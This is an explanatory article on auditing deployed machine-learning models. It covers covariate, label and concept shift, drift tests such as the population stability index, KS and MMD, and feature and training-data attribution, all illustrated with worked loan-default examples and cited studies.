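# Input Drift and Training-Data Influence in Audits of Deployed AI Models

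## What an audit of a deployed model has to explain

A machine-learning model turns an input into an output using a large set of numbers, called parameters, which a training program has adjusted to fit past data. A model is deployed when an organisation starts using it on new cases. After that, the parameters normally stay fixed while the cases keep changing. An audit of a deployed model tries to explain its current behaviour by determining which parts of an input affect its predictions, which training data made it respond to them that way, and whether each explanation still holds when new cases differ from the training data.

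### Training, deployment and the duty to monitor

Take a model that estimates the probability that a loan applicant will default. Its input features are facts about the applicant, such as income, debt and type of employment contract. A training example is a past loan: the borrower's features, written $x$, together with the outcome, or label, $y$ (1 for default, 0 for repayment). The model computes a prediction $f_\theta(x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters. A loss function $l$ measures how bad that prediction is when the true answer is $y$, and training looks for parameters that make the average loss over all $n$ examples small:

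$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} l\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The training program finds the parameter values using the gradient, a list that gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The program takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient of their loss, adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with the next batch. An example influences the finished model only through these small adjustments, and the parameters contain no record of which examples caused which changes, so tracing a prediction back to its sources requires special methods.

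A language model fits the same description. Its features are tokens (words or pieces of words), the label is the next token in the text, and the loss is high when the model gives that token a low probability. But a chatbot's answer often has no single correct label, unlike a loan, which eventually either defaults or doesn't.

Developers usually test a model before deployment on held-out examples, which come from the same period as the training data but are not used in training. A good score on these examples is little evidence of how the model will perform in later years. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained image and text models on data up to a series of cut-off dates and scored each one on earlier and later periods. One of their datasets contains 37,921 American yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013. The models with the highest accuracy on their own period tended to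 degrade fastest, because the localised details they relied on were often the ones that changed most.

A lender may also have changed its model since launch. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) compares several ways of maintaining a credit model, using 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018. Rahman and Tabassum trained one version on loans issued before 2010 and never updated it. They recalibrated a second version's probabilities every year, which doesn't change how it ranks applicants, and fully retrained a third every year on the previous three years of loans. A selective policy, which intervened only after the inputs had shifted past a threshold, cut retraining-related cost by about 73% compared with yearly retraining, under relative prices that they assumed. A lender that follows such a policy updates its model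 at irregular intervals, so an auditor needs the version history, because an attribution computed on last year's parameters may describe a model that is no longer in use.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime (current wording in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety law. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the Annex III uses. On the reasoning of the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), the monitoring duty has no practical effect before those dates because no system yet counts as high-risk. A private lender's credit-assessment model that is already on the market by 2 December 2027 stays outside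 the duty unless its design later changes significantly.

### Three kinds of shift

A shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it now receives. Drift is a shift that develops over time after deployment. Other shifts are present from the first day. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a startup that wanted to develop a blood test for a disease of older men. It lacked healthy older volunteers, so it took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could tell the students from the patients almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet and many other differences unrelated to the disease.

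Three quantities can change: the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$; the frequency of each correct answer, $P(Y)$; and the probability of each answer for a given input, $P(Y \mid X)$. For simplicity, suppose the loan model uses only one feature, whether the applicant has a permanent or temporary contract, and has learned the default rates in its training data exactly. The figures below are invented.

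| Situation | Temporary contracts among applicants | Default rate, permanent | Default rate, temporary | Default rate overall | Temporary contracts among defaulters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 25% | 4% | 12% | 6% | 50% |
| Covariate shift | 50% | 4% | 12% | 8% | 75% |
| Label shift | 27% | 8% | 23% | 12% | 50% |
| Concept shift | 25% | 16% | 12% | 15% | 20% |

Covariate shift is a change in $P(X)$ while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. Here the lender has begun to advertise to temporary workers, who now make up half of all applicants. Each kind of applicant is as risky as before, so the model's predictions of 4% and 12% remain correct. Real models, however, tend to fit worst where training examples were few, and covariate shift can bring many more such cases.

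Under label shift, $P(Y)$ changes while the distribution of inputs for each answer, $P(X \mid Y)$, stays the same. This happens if a recession multiplies every borrower's odds of default by the same factor (about 2.1 in the table). Defaults double, but half of the defaulters still have temporary contracts. The model now understates everyone's risk but still ranks applicants correctly, and recalibration could correct its estimates. Dive into Deep Learning points out that label shift is the natural assumption when the answer causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift when the input causes the answer. Loans look more like the second case, so the example is a little artificial.

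Concept shift is a change in the correct answer for the same input, that is, in $P(Y \mid X)$. Suppose a large local employer closes, and most of its staff had permanent contracts. Permanent workers now default more often than temporary ones, so the model ranks applicants in the wrong order, which recalibration can't fix. Because the applicants look just as they did in training, an auditor without new labels can't tell that anything has changed.

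The overall default rate rises in all three cases, so a rise alone doesn't identify which one occurred. For this reason, it is safer to define label shift by a fixed $P(X \mid Y)$, as the textbook does, than by a change in $P(Y)$ alone, as Holzinger and Colletti do, because the looser definition would also count the new advertising as label shift. A change in $P(Y \mid X)$ doesn't identify the case either, because it also occurs under label shift whenever the features leave the outcome uncertain. The last column of the table distinguishes the recession from the factory closure, and filling it in requires labels.

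In practice, these kinds of change mix. Dive into Deep Learning describes a hypothetical lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender acts on this, all applicants start wearing Oxfords, without becoming any more creditworthy. Using the model has changed both the distribution of footwear and the default rate among people who wear Oxfords.

### Which feature, and which training example

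When a loan model rejects an applicant, an auditor can try to trace the decision to the applicant's input or to the training data. Feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction. Training data attribution scores how much each past loan in the training data contributed to the model's responding that way. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that the two families of methods share most of their techniques and differ in what they attribute the output to. A gradient method for features holds the parameters fixed and measures how the output changes when the input changes slightly. A gradient method for training data uses the gradients of the loss with respect to the parameters, both for the training example and for the query, which is the prediction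 the auditor wants to trace.

The answers can be unrelated, and a model small enough to solve by hand is enough to prove it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) contains an example with two features in which a single training example carries the whole of a prediction. Put into terms of loans, let $x_1$ be debt above the lender's usual level, $x_2$ the number of payments the borrower missed last year, and $y$ the eventual loss on the loan in thousands of euros. The model is $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights:

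$$\sum_i (y_i-w_1x_{i1}-w_2x_{i2})^2+w_1^2+w_2^2$$

All the past borrowers but one had missed no payments. The exception had ordinary debt ($x_1=0$), two missed payments and a loss of 2. No borrower has both features above zero, so the two weights separate and

$$w_2=\frac{\sum_i x_{i2}y_i}{\sum_i x_{i2}^2+1}=\frac{4}{4+1}=0.8$$

A new applicant with ordinary debt and one missed payment gets a predicted loss of 0.8. The missed-payments feature accounts for all of it. If the lender deletes that one old record from the training data and retrains, $w_2$ and the prediction both drop to 0. The leave-one-out effect, the change in output after retraining without one example, is therefore the full 0.8.

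Suppose a second lender has the same records, except that four borrowers replace the one exception. Each of the four has ordinary debt, missed one payment and cost the lender 1. The sums are the same, so $w_2$ is again $4/(4+1)=0.8$ and the two lenders have identical models. Any feature attribution computed from only the model and the applicant must therefore be the same for both. But deleting one of the second lender's four records lowers the prediction only from 0.8 to $3/(3+1)=0.75$.

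If the first lender's crucial record was a typing error, the feature answer ("missed payments") would be the same, and an auditor could not tell from it that the weight rests on a mistake. The second lender's case shows a problem with training data attribution itself. Each of the four records has a leave-one-out effect of 0.05, for a total of 0.2, but removing all four together takes away the whole 0.8. Records that duplicate one another can each look unimportant. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of leave-one-out scores, which do not account for interactions between data points. Leave-one-out scoring also requires too much retraining. A lender with a million past loans would have to retrain the model a million times to score them all, so most methods, including influence functions, estimate the effect without retraining.

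Neither kind of attribution uses the live labels, so if missed payments stopped predicting losses, both would still describe the model correctly even though its prediction would be wrong.

### The order of the steps and the access they need

An audit starts with the steps that need the least effort and access. The first is a drift test, a statistical comparison of training inputs with live ones. Drift may affect features the model hardly uses, so the auditor next measures which features drive the predictions and whether that has changed. Explaining a loss of accuracy requires labels, which take a long time to arrive for loans. Rahman and Tabassum could compute accuracy for a given year only once the outcomes of its loans had come in. The auditor needs these labels to have a well-defined failure to trace back to training data. The tracing methods are approximate, so the auditor has to check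 the result and finally change the suspect data, retrain the model, and see whether its behaviour changes as predicted.

| Step | Access needed | What an auditor without it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Test the inputs | Live inputs; a sample of training inputs | Say whether the cases have changed |
| Test reliance on features | Inputs from both periods; the ability to run the model, or its parameters for gradient methods | Say which features matter on real cases, or whether that has changed |
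| Explain lost accuracy | Live inputs and live labels; labelled data from the training period; the model's predictions | Show that accuracy fell, or tell a pure concept shift from no change |
| Trace to training data | Parameters; training data | Name the examples behind a prediction |
| Check the trace | Parameters; training data; the ability to retrain, at least on a small scale | Know whether removing high-scoring examples has the predicted effect |
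| Intervene | Training data; the ability to retrain; the test that exposed the behaviour | Confirm that the data caused the behaviour |

Even if the auditor finds no problem at the first step, they still need to do the third, because the factory closure doesn't change the inputs.

An outside auditor who can only submit applications and read the scores can still use the simplest feature methods, which blank out or replace one feature at a time and rerun the model. The number of runs grows with the number of features. The auditor also has to invent the applicants, and without live inputs can't know whether they resemble the real ones.

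There is no such workaround for training data, and even full cooperation may come too late. TracIn, one of the methods that Zhang and colleagues survey, adds up gradient comparisons across the training run, so it needs copies of the parameters saved at different stages. If a lender kept only the final version, no later auditor can use TracIn unless the lender can repeat the run. If the lender has also deleted the training records, nobody can carry out the last three steps.

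## Testing whether the inputs have changed

A drift test compares a reference sample, which represents the data the model learned from, with a live window of recent cases. It measures the difference as a number, and the auditor has to judge whether chance alone could have produced a number that large. Because drift tests don't use labels, a lender can run them as soon as applications come in, but they can't detect a pure concept shift like the factory closure.

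### Choosing the reference and the window

The reference data normally comes from the training period. A test on raw features can use the training examples themselves. For a test on something the model computes, such as its scores, held-out examples from the same period are safer, because models often behave differently on examples they were trained on.

An auditor can keep the reference fixed or let it move forward with the live window. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) compared each window of some artificial data streams with the window just before it, but used one fixed sample from before the drift for data from the Turkish online retailer Trendyol. The choice matters most when drift is slow. Suppose the share of temporary workers among a lender's applicants rises from 25% to 50% over ten months, by 2.5 percentage points a month. With 300 applicants a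 month, that monthly change is smaller than ordinary sampling error, so an auditor who compares each month with the previous one may never notice the drift. If the auditor instead compares the tenth month with the training data, the difference is 25 points.

A fixed reference therefore suits an audit of a model whose parameters don't change. Rahman and Tabassum instead measured drift against roughly the preceding three years. That is reasonable for deciding when to update a model, but it could understate how far the data had moved from the pre-2010 data used to train their never-updated version.

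Seasonal patterns complicate the use of both fixed and moving references. If a fixed reference covers a whole year, every December looks like drift. With a moving reference, the alarm can go off twice, once when the Christmas season begins and again when it ends. Comparing December with an earlier December avoids both problems but uses only about a twelfth of the reference data. Annual windows also remove the seasonal effect, but they can delay detection by up to a year. Shorter windows give earlier but noisier results, and the thresholds banks customarily use are not adjusted for that noise.

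### The population stability index

The population stability index is the most widely used drift measure in credit risk. The auditor divides a feature into bins and compares the share of cases in each. If bin $j$ holds a share $q_j$ of the reference and $p_j$ of the live window, then

$$\mathrm{PSI}=\sum_j (p_j-q_j)\,\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

Suppose a lender sorts applicants into low, middle and high debt, and the shares change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4:

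$$(-0.2)\ln\frac{0.3}{0.5}+0\cdot\ln\frac{0.3}{0.3}+0.2\ln\frac{0.4}{0.2}=0.102+0+0.139\approx 0.24$$

Rises and falls both add to the total, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign.

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the usual thresholds to Edward Lewis's 1994 book on credit scoring. In Lewis's example, an index below 0.1 calls for no action, one between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean the lender has to rebuild the model. The 0.24 above falls just short of the top band. But *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper threshold at 0.2, which would make the same change "significant". Lewis didn't derive his thresholds from a sample size or an amount of change a model can tolerate.

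How large an index chance alone can produce depends heavily on sample size. If nothing has changed, the index multiplied by the number of live cases approximately follows a chi-square distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than there are bins. With three bins, this product exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time, so an index of 0.24 is unlikely to arise by chance with more than about 25 applicants. With ten bins and 50 applicants, the index averages about $9/50=0.18$ even when there is no shift.

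Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million samples for each of several settings with equal bins. With ten bins, 50 cases and no shift, the index reached 0.25 in 23.6% of samples. With 500 cases and a real shift whose true index was 0.1, it reached 0.25 in only 0.03%. This second result is expected, because the index settles near its true value in large samples and 0.1 is well below 0.25, but they present it as a failure to detect change. A larger sample can't show whether a shift of 0.1 should trigger a rebuild, because that depends on the model.

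They propose a chi-square statistic instead, with thresholds that depend on the sample size and on a tolerance, which is the largest change in any category's share that the lender will accept. But their recommended tolerance is a multiple of the sampling error, so it shrinks as the sample grows. For 10,000 borrowers in 20 equal categories, a change equivalent to about 15 borrowers in each category of 500 is enough to move the result from green to amber. A large lender would probably do better to base the tolerance on the losses it can bear.

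Empty bins are a separate problem because the index becomes infinite when a category occurs in only one of the samples, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) point out in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. The formula that Potgieter and colleagues use leaves out any bin with no live cases, so a category that disappears adds no term of its own to the index. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest reporting the overlap of the two distributions, which is the sum of the smaller share in each bin. In the debt example the overlap is $0.3+0.3+0.2=0.8$, which is easy to explain to a manager.

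### False alarms from large samples and many features

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test works without bins. For every value $x$ of a feature, it compares the share of reference cases at or below $x$ with the share of live cases at or below $x$, and it takes the largest gap:

$$D=\max_x\left|F_{\text{live}}(x)-F_{\text{ref}}(x)\right|$$

In the debt example the gap is 0.2. The test responds to changes in the average, spread or shape of a feature, but it needs values with a natural order, so it doesn't suit a feature such as whether the customer applied in a branch, online or by phone. It is also weak at detecting changes in rare groups. If the share of applicants with extreme debt doubles from 1% to 2%, the gap is only 0.01, which wouldn't be significant at the 5% level even with 10,000 live applicants.

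Very large samples create the opposite problem. du Pisanie and colleagues take a development sample of 100,000 clients, half of them men, and a later sample of the same size in which 50.5% are men. The KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%, meaning that if the true share were still 50%, a gap this large would occur about once in 700 samples. The change is probably real but trivial, with a stability index of 0.0001. With enough data, almost any difference is hard to explain by chance, so an auditor also needs a measure of its size.

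An auditor who tests 200 features at the 5% level should expect about ten false alarms even if none of them has changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, here giving 0.025%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the round at or below 5%. The stricter level also makes real changes harder to find. With 500 live applicants and a very large reference sample, the gap that counts as significant rises from about 0.06 to about 0.095. Running the corrected round every day can still produce one or two false alarms a month.

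In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) tested this kind of monitoring on Adult Income, a public census dataset with 14 features. Singh drew a batch from the reference data on each of 30 simulated days, so any alarm was false. The results were averaged over five random seeds. The stability index used ten bins and a threshold of 0.2.

| Cases per day | Days with a false alarm, stability index | Days with a false alarm, KS test |
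|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 300 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The index was useless below about 200 cases a day. The detailed KS results are identical with and without the Bonferroni correction, so they don't support Singh's conclusion that it cut false alarms substantially. Fourteen independent, uncorrected tests should also have raised an alarm on about half the days if any one of them was enough. The software may already have applied a correction by default. The experiment is good evidence about the index and small batches, but not about the correction.

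No multiple-testing correction prevents false alarms when a feature is certain to differ between the reference and live samples. In the Trendyol data, Pullu and colleagues kept some columns that behave like identifiers, and they drew the two samples in different ways. The KS test with a Bonferroni correction then raised an alarm for every window, whether or not there was drift. An auditor should remove identifier-like columns before testing.

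### Changes that no single feature shows

Every feature can keep its distribution while the combinations of feature values change. In an invented example, half of the applicants have a low income and half have high debt both before and after the change, but the share with both is different.

| Applicants | Training data | Live window |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, low debt | 40% | 10% |
| Low income, high debt | 10% | 40% |
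| High income, low debt | 10% | 40% |
| High income, high debt | 40% | 10% |

The stability index and the KS gap are zero for each feature on its own, yet the group most likely to struggle with repayments has quadrupled. The index is 1.66 when computed on the four combinations of the two features. This works for two features, but 20 yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations, and most of those bins would be empty.

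Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids bins by comparing pairs of cases. A kernel function gives each pair a similarity, usually $k(x,x')=\exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, which is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they differ more. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the reference, plus the average within the live window, minus twice the average between the two. With each feature coded as 0 or 1 and $\sigma=1$, two applicants from the same period in the table have an average similarity of 0.659, and two from different periods 0.631, so the squared MMD is $0.659+0.659-2\times0.631=0.056$. To judge whether chance could explain this value, the auditor pools the two samples, randomly reassigns cases to "reference" and "live" many times, and counts how often the shuffled data give a value at least as large.

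With a suitable kernel and unlimited data, MMD detects any difference between two distributions, but with limited data it can miss obvious ones. Singh also added up to 20 years to the ages in the census data. The KS test raised an alarm on up to 90% of the drift days, while MMD with default settings detected almost nothing. MMD combines all 14 features into one distance, so ordinary variation in the other features can hide a change in one, especially if they are on different scales. One remedy is to learn the kernel that makes the test most powerful. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) includes such a method as a comparison.

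Comparing all pairs also takes a lot of computation. Pullu and colleagues used an approximation that converts each case into 200 numbers and compares their averages, so computation grows in proportion to the number of rows. They injected four types of drift into a Trendyol table of 137.5 million rows and tested 11 columns together. With a threshold calibrated on undrifted data, the approximate MMD flagged 80.4% of windows with strong drift and 3.2% of stable ones. When the injection altered only 0.29% to 0.57% of rows, the method couldn't reliably distinguish drifted windows from stable ones. These rates don't directly apply to a test of inputs alone, because the columns included an artificial target variable and some of the injected drift changed that target.

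An auditor can also test for drift with a classifier. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) describes a procedure in which the auditor labels reference cases 0 and live cases 1, trains a classifier on half of them, and measures its accuracy on the other half. If the two samples come from the same distribution, accuracy should be close to 50%. With 1,000 held-out cases, half of them live, accuracy above about 53% is hard to explain by chance. The auditor can also rank the live cases by how confidently the classifier labels them live, then inspect the top-ranked ones to see what has changed.

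The classifier determines which changes this test can find. A decision tree could learn combinations of the two features in the table, but a logistic regression would learn nothing from them because their averages are the same in both periods. Singh used logistic regression, which detected the altered ages on at most 46% of drift days.

### Text and images

Auditors use a neural network to convert each text or image into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for similar items. They run the tests on these embeddings because testing each pixel or word separately makes little sense. They have to use the same network for both samples, since a new version would change the numbers even if the data stayed the same.

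Rabanser and colleagues compared several such representations on two sets of small images, which they had altered by adding noise, making adversarial changes or removing images from one class. Two-sample tests worked best on the outputs of a classifier already trained to label the images. But any compression discards information, and they note that it is easy to construct a shift that changes the inputs but not their compressed version.

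*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a monitor that can apply the KS test to a classifier's scores and MMD to its embeddings. If users start writing about a new subject but the distribution of scores stays the same, only the test on embeddings can detect the change.

### Why a detected shift may do no harm

A feature can drift without mattering, either because the model barely uses it or because the model is equally accurate on the new cases. Shifts in two features can also cancel out in the average score, as du Pisanie and colleagues point out, so a stable average doesn't prove that the inputs are stable. Attribution drift, a change in how much the model relies on its features, requires a separate measurement.

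Holzinger and Colletti's yearbook experiments show that models can lose very different amounts of accuracy on the same new data. They tested 21 image models that predicted the sitter's sex, comparing each model's accuracy in the cut-off year with its average accuracy in later years. A large convolutional network, which builds its features from small patches of the image, fell from about 93% to 79%. The smallest network without any built-in spatial structure fell only from 69% to 62%, but the convolutional network was still much more accurate in later years.

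Holzinger and Colletti conclude that pretrained encoders, which they froze except for a final layer, degrade more gradually. That holds on average over all cut-off years, but the average includes very early cut-offs at which most models were close to guessing and had little accuracy to lose. For models trained up to 1944, the frozen encoders lost 21.4 points and the convolutional networks 16.7. For models trained up to 1978, every family did better on later portraits than on those from 1978 itself, even though hairstyles and clothes kept changing. Results on text also varied. The encoder DeBERTa-v3 was the most stable of all models at predicting ratings from Amazon reviews, but one of the two least stable at sorting scientific papers by subject. Because the families also differ in size and the study has no significance tests, it is better evidence that harm depends on the model and task than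 for any ranking of architectures.

Landers (2026), in *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, gives a mathematical account of this dependence. Let $r(t)$ be the model's expected loss at time $t$, $T$ the length of the deployment, and $U$ a moment picked at random from it. The inputs $X_t$ move with velocity $\dot X_t$, and the Jacobian $J_f$ contains the rates at which the model's output changes with each input. Then

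$$\mathrm{Var}\big(r(U)\big)\le\frac{\beta^2T}{\pi^2}\int_0^T\mathbb{E}\,\lVert J_f(X_t)\,\dot X_t\rVert^2\,dt$$

where $\beta$ limits how fast the loss can change relative to the output. The product $J_f\dot X_t$ is the speed at which drift moves the model's predictions. The small loan model in the previous section adds 0.8 to the predicted loss for each missed payment. Suppose missed payments rise steadily by 0.5 per applicant over one year, and $\beta=1$. The product is 0.4 and the bound is $0.4^2/\pi^2\approx0.016$. If the expected loss does rise in a straight line by 0.4, its variance is $0.4^2/12\approx0.013$, so the bound is fairly tight here. If only the applicants' ages change, which the model doesn't use, the bound is zero.

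That zero would be wrong if older applicants default more often, because the model's errors would then change as the population ages even though its predictions don't. The bound assumes this doesn't happen, and covariate shift alone doesn't justify the assumption. Landers added a remainder term for such cases and tested it in simulations where the probability of the correct label varied with the drifting input. The simple bound failed in all 400 runs of models trained to be insensitive to the drift, while the extended bound held. Neither version covers concept shift.

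The strongest practical evidence comes from a set of 16 gas sensors that aged over three years. Landers used the early batches of data to estimate four directions of drift in the 128-dimensional data, then trained a classifier to be less sensitive along them. On the later batches, average accuracy across five gases rose from 57.6% to 68.0%. Reducing sensitivity along four random directions gave 57.4%, so the choice of directions seems to matter.

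The idea has weaker support as a warning signal. Landers checked whether the size of the drift in one period predicted the size of the next change in loss. The rank correlation was 0.17 for air-quality sensors and −0.34 for electricity demand in the Moroccan city of Tetouan. A score that multiplied squared drift by the model's sensitivity, averaged over two or three periods, had a correlation of 0.31 to 0.35. But the Tetouan data cover only six months of deployment, and sensitivity alone did about as well there (0.33).

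Rabanser and colleagues suggest a more direct check. The auditor takes the live cases that the old-versus-new classifier most confidently identifies as new, has an expert label them, and measures the model's accuracy on them. This requires far fewer labels than a full evaluation, but it covers only the most unusual cases, so poor accuracy there doesn't show how much accuracy has fallen overall. The check also requires an expert who can determine the correct answers right away, which is possible for a photograph but not for whether a loan made last week will be repaid.

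## Measuring which features drive predictions, and whether that has changed

An auditor who finds drift next needs to know whether it affects features the model relies on. The auditor can compute feature attributions for training-period and live cases, then test for attribution drift, which is a change over time in the distribution or ranking of the attributions. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) distinguishes monitoring before a model's predictions reach users, when nobody has the correct answers yet, from monitoring after the answers arrive. Attribution drift is useful at the earlier stage because computing attributions doesn't require labels.

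### Shapley values and background data

The standard method for tabular models uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features and the winnings are the prediction. Let $N$ be the set of all $p$ features, and let $v(T)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $T$ are known. The Shapley value of feature $j$ is

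$$\phi_j=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|T|!\,(p-|T|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(T\cup\{j\})-v(T)\big]$$

The square brackets contain the change in output when feature $j$ joins the features in $T$. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those features come before $j$, so $\phi_j$ is the feature's average contribution over all orders. With two features there are only two orders, and

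$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big[v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\big]$$

A trained model needs a value for every feature, so the auditor can't simply leave one out. SHAP, the family of methods that most software uses, fills the gaps from background data, a sample of other cases. To compute $v(T)$, the program keeps the applicant's own values for the features in $T$, copies the remaining values from a background case, and runs the model. It repeats this for all $m$ background cases $b^{(1)},\dots,b^{(m)}$ and takes the average:

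$$v(T)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m f\big(x_T,\,b^{(i)}_{N\setminus T}\big)$$

The value $v(N)$, with every feature known, is the model's prediction for the applicant, and $v(\varnothing)$, with none known, is the average prediction for the background data. The Shapley values always add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, and a feature that the model doesn't use has a Shapley value of zero.

The choice of background data changes the scores. The small loan model in the first section adds 0.8 to the predicted loss for each missed payment. If borrowers in the background data missed 0.25 payments on average, an applicant who missed one gets a missed-payment score of $0.8\times(1-0.25)=0.6$. If the background data contain only borrowers who missed exactly one payment, the same applicant's score is zero. Both scores are correct, but the first is how much the applicant's missed payments raise the predicted loss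 above an average borrower's, and the second compares the applicant only with borrowers who have the same payment record.

The computation needed for an exact answer grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, and the model must be run on every background case for each subset. Programs therefore sample subsets or use shortcuts for particular kinds of model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) averaged over 100 background cases and 500 subsets in its tabular experiments.

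### Gradients, and features in text

An auditor who has the model's parameters can instead compute the gradient of the prediction with respect to each input. This is much cheaper, but it describes the model only very close to the case in question. Integrated Gradients covers a longer distance. It averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $b$ to the actual input $x$, then multiplies by the difference between them:

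$$\mathrm{IG}_j=(x_j-b_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)\,d\alpha$$

These scores add up to $f(x)-f(b)$, so the baseline plays much the same role as background data do for Shapley values.

In text, the feature is usually a token. A gradient method scores every number in the token's embedding, and the auditor adds up these scores to get one per token. A Shapley method treats some tokens as absent by deleting them or replacing them with a placeholder, which can produce text unlike anything in the training data. Comparing periods is harder still, because the fifth word of one message doesn't correspond to the fifth word of the next. An auditor would first have to group the tokens, for example by word or subject. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for tabular data, described below, but leaves open whether it would be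 useful for text or images.

### A change in how two features combine

Suppose a model computes $f(x)=x_1x_2$. In the training data both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and they are uncorrelated. After deployment their correlation rises to 0.8, while each feature keeps its own distribution. With the training data as background, knowing only one feature gives an average output of zero, because the other feature averages zero:

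$$v(\varnothing)=v(\{1\})=v(\{2\})=0,\qquad v(\{1,2\})=x_1x_2,\qquad \phi_1=\phi_2=\tfrac12x_1x_2$$

For features with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of $x_1x_2$ is their correlation. The mean attribution of each feature therefore rises from 0 to 0.4, although there is no change for a test on either feature alone to detect. If the features are normally distributed, the share of cases with positive attributions rises from 50% to about 80%, so a KS test on the attributions would need only a few dozen live cases to detect the change.

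Plain gradients would not show this change, because the gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which has the same distribution as before. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives $\tfrac12x_1x_2$, the same as the Shapley value.

A test on the model's predictions would also find the change, because the mean prediction moves from 0 to 0.8. Attributions add more information when changes in the features cancel out in the predictions. In an example from Mougan and colleagues, a model computes $x_1+x_2$. At first $x_1$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ between 1 and 2, and then the two swap ranges. The predictions keep the same distribution, but the mean attribution of $x_1$ rises by 1 and that of $x_2$ falls by 1.

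Mougan and colleagues also tried the product example with a smaller correlation of 0.2 and a gradient-boosted model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. They drew 50,000 cases from each period. KS tests on the two raw features gave p-values of 0.33 and 0.60, while tests on their attributions gave values below $10^{-147}$. These values are so small mostly because the samples are large. For an exact product of normal features, a correlation of 0.2 raises the share of positive attributions only from 50% to 56%.

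### Monitoring tools from Amazon and Google

SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning platform, monitors attribution drift by comparing rankings. It combines the SHAP values of many cases into one score per feature, ranks the features in the training data and in the live data, and calculates the normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). Let $a(f)$ be the attribution of feature $f$ in the training data, $f_i$ the feature in place $i$ of the training ranking, and $f'_i$ the feature in place $i$ of the live ranking. Then

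$$\mathrm{nDCG}=\frac{\sum_i a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_i a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}$$

A value of 1 means that the ranking hasn't changed. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* illustrates the formula with a hypothetical model for college admissions:

| Applicant's feature | Score in training | Score after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| SAT score | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Grade average | 0.50 | 0.20 |
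| Class rank | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The ranking has reversed completely, so

$$\mathrm{nDCG}=\frac{0.05/1+0.50/1.585+0.70/2}{0.70/1+0.50/1.585+0.05/2}=\frac{0.716}{1.040}\approx0.69$$

SageMaker raises an alert when the value is below 0.90. AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations* lists the same threshold and gives sample alerts at 0.76 and 0.73. The threshold is fairly tolerant. If only the SAT score and the grade average had swapped places, the value would be 0.93, and the college would get no alert even though the most important feature had changed.

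The formula also uses only the order of the live attributions, not their size. Live values of 0.31, 0.32 and 0.33 in the same reversed order would also give 0.69. In the product example, both features always have equal attributions, so nDCG stays at 1 however strong the correlation becomes. Similarly, Mougan and colleagues prove that if every feature in a linear model rises by the same amount, all the attributions can change while their order stays the same.

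Google's Vertex AI compares distributions instead. Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* distinguishes skew, a difference between production and the training data, from drift, a change within production over time. Only the skew check requires the training data. By default, the service monitors every numerical and categorical feature and sends an alert when a feature's statistical distance from the baseline exceeds 0.3. Customers can have it monitor attributions as well as inputs. Google Cloud points out that attributions can shift when interactions between features change, even if each feature's own distribution stays the same, as in the product example.

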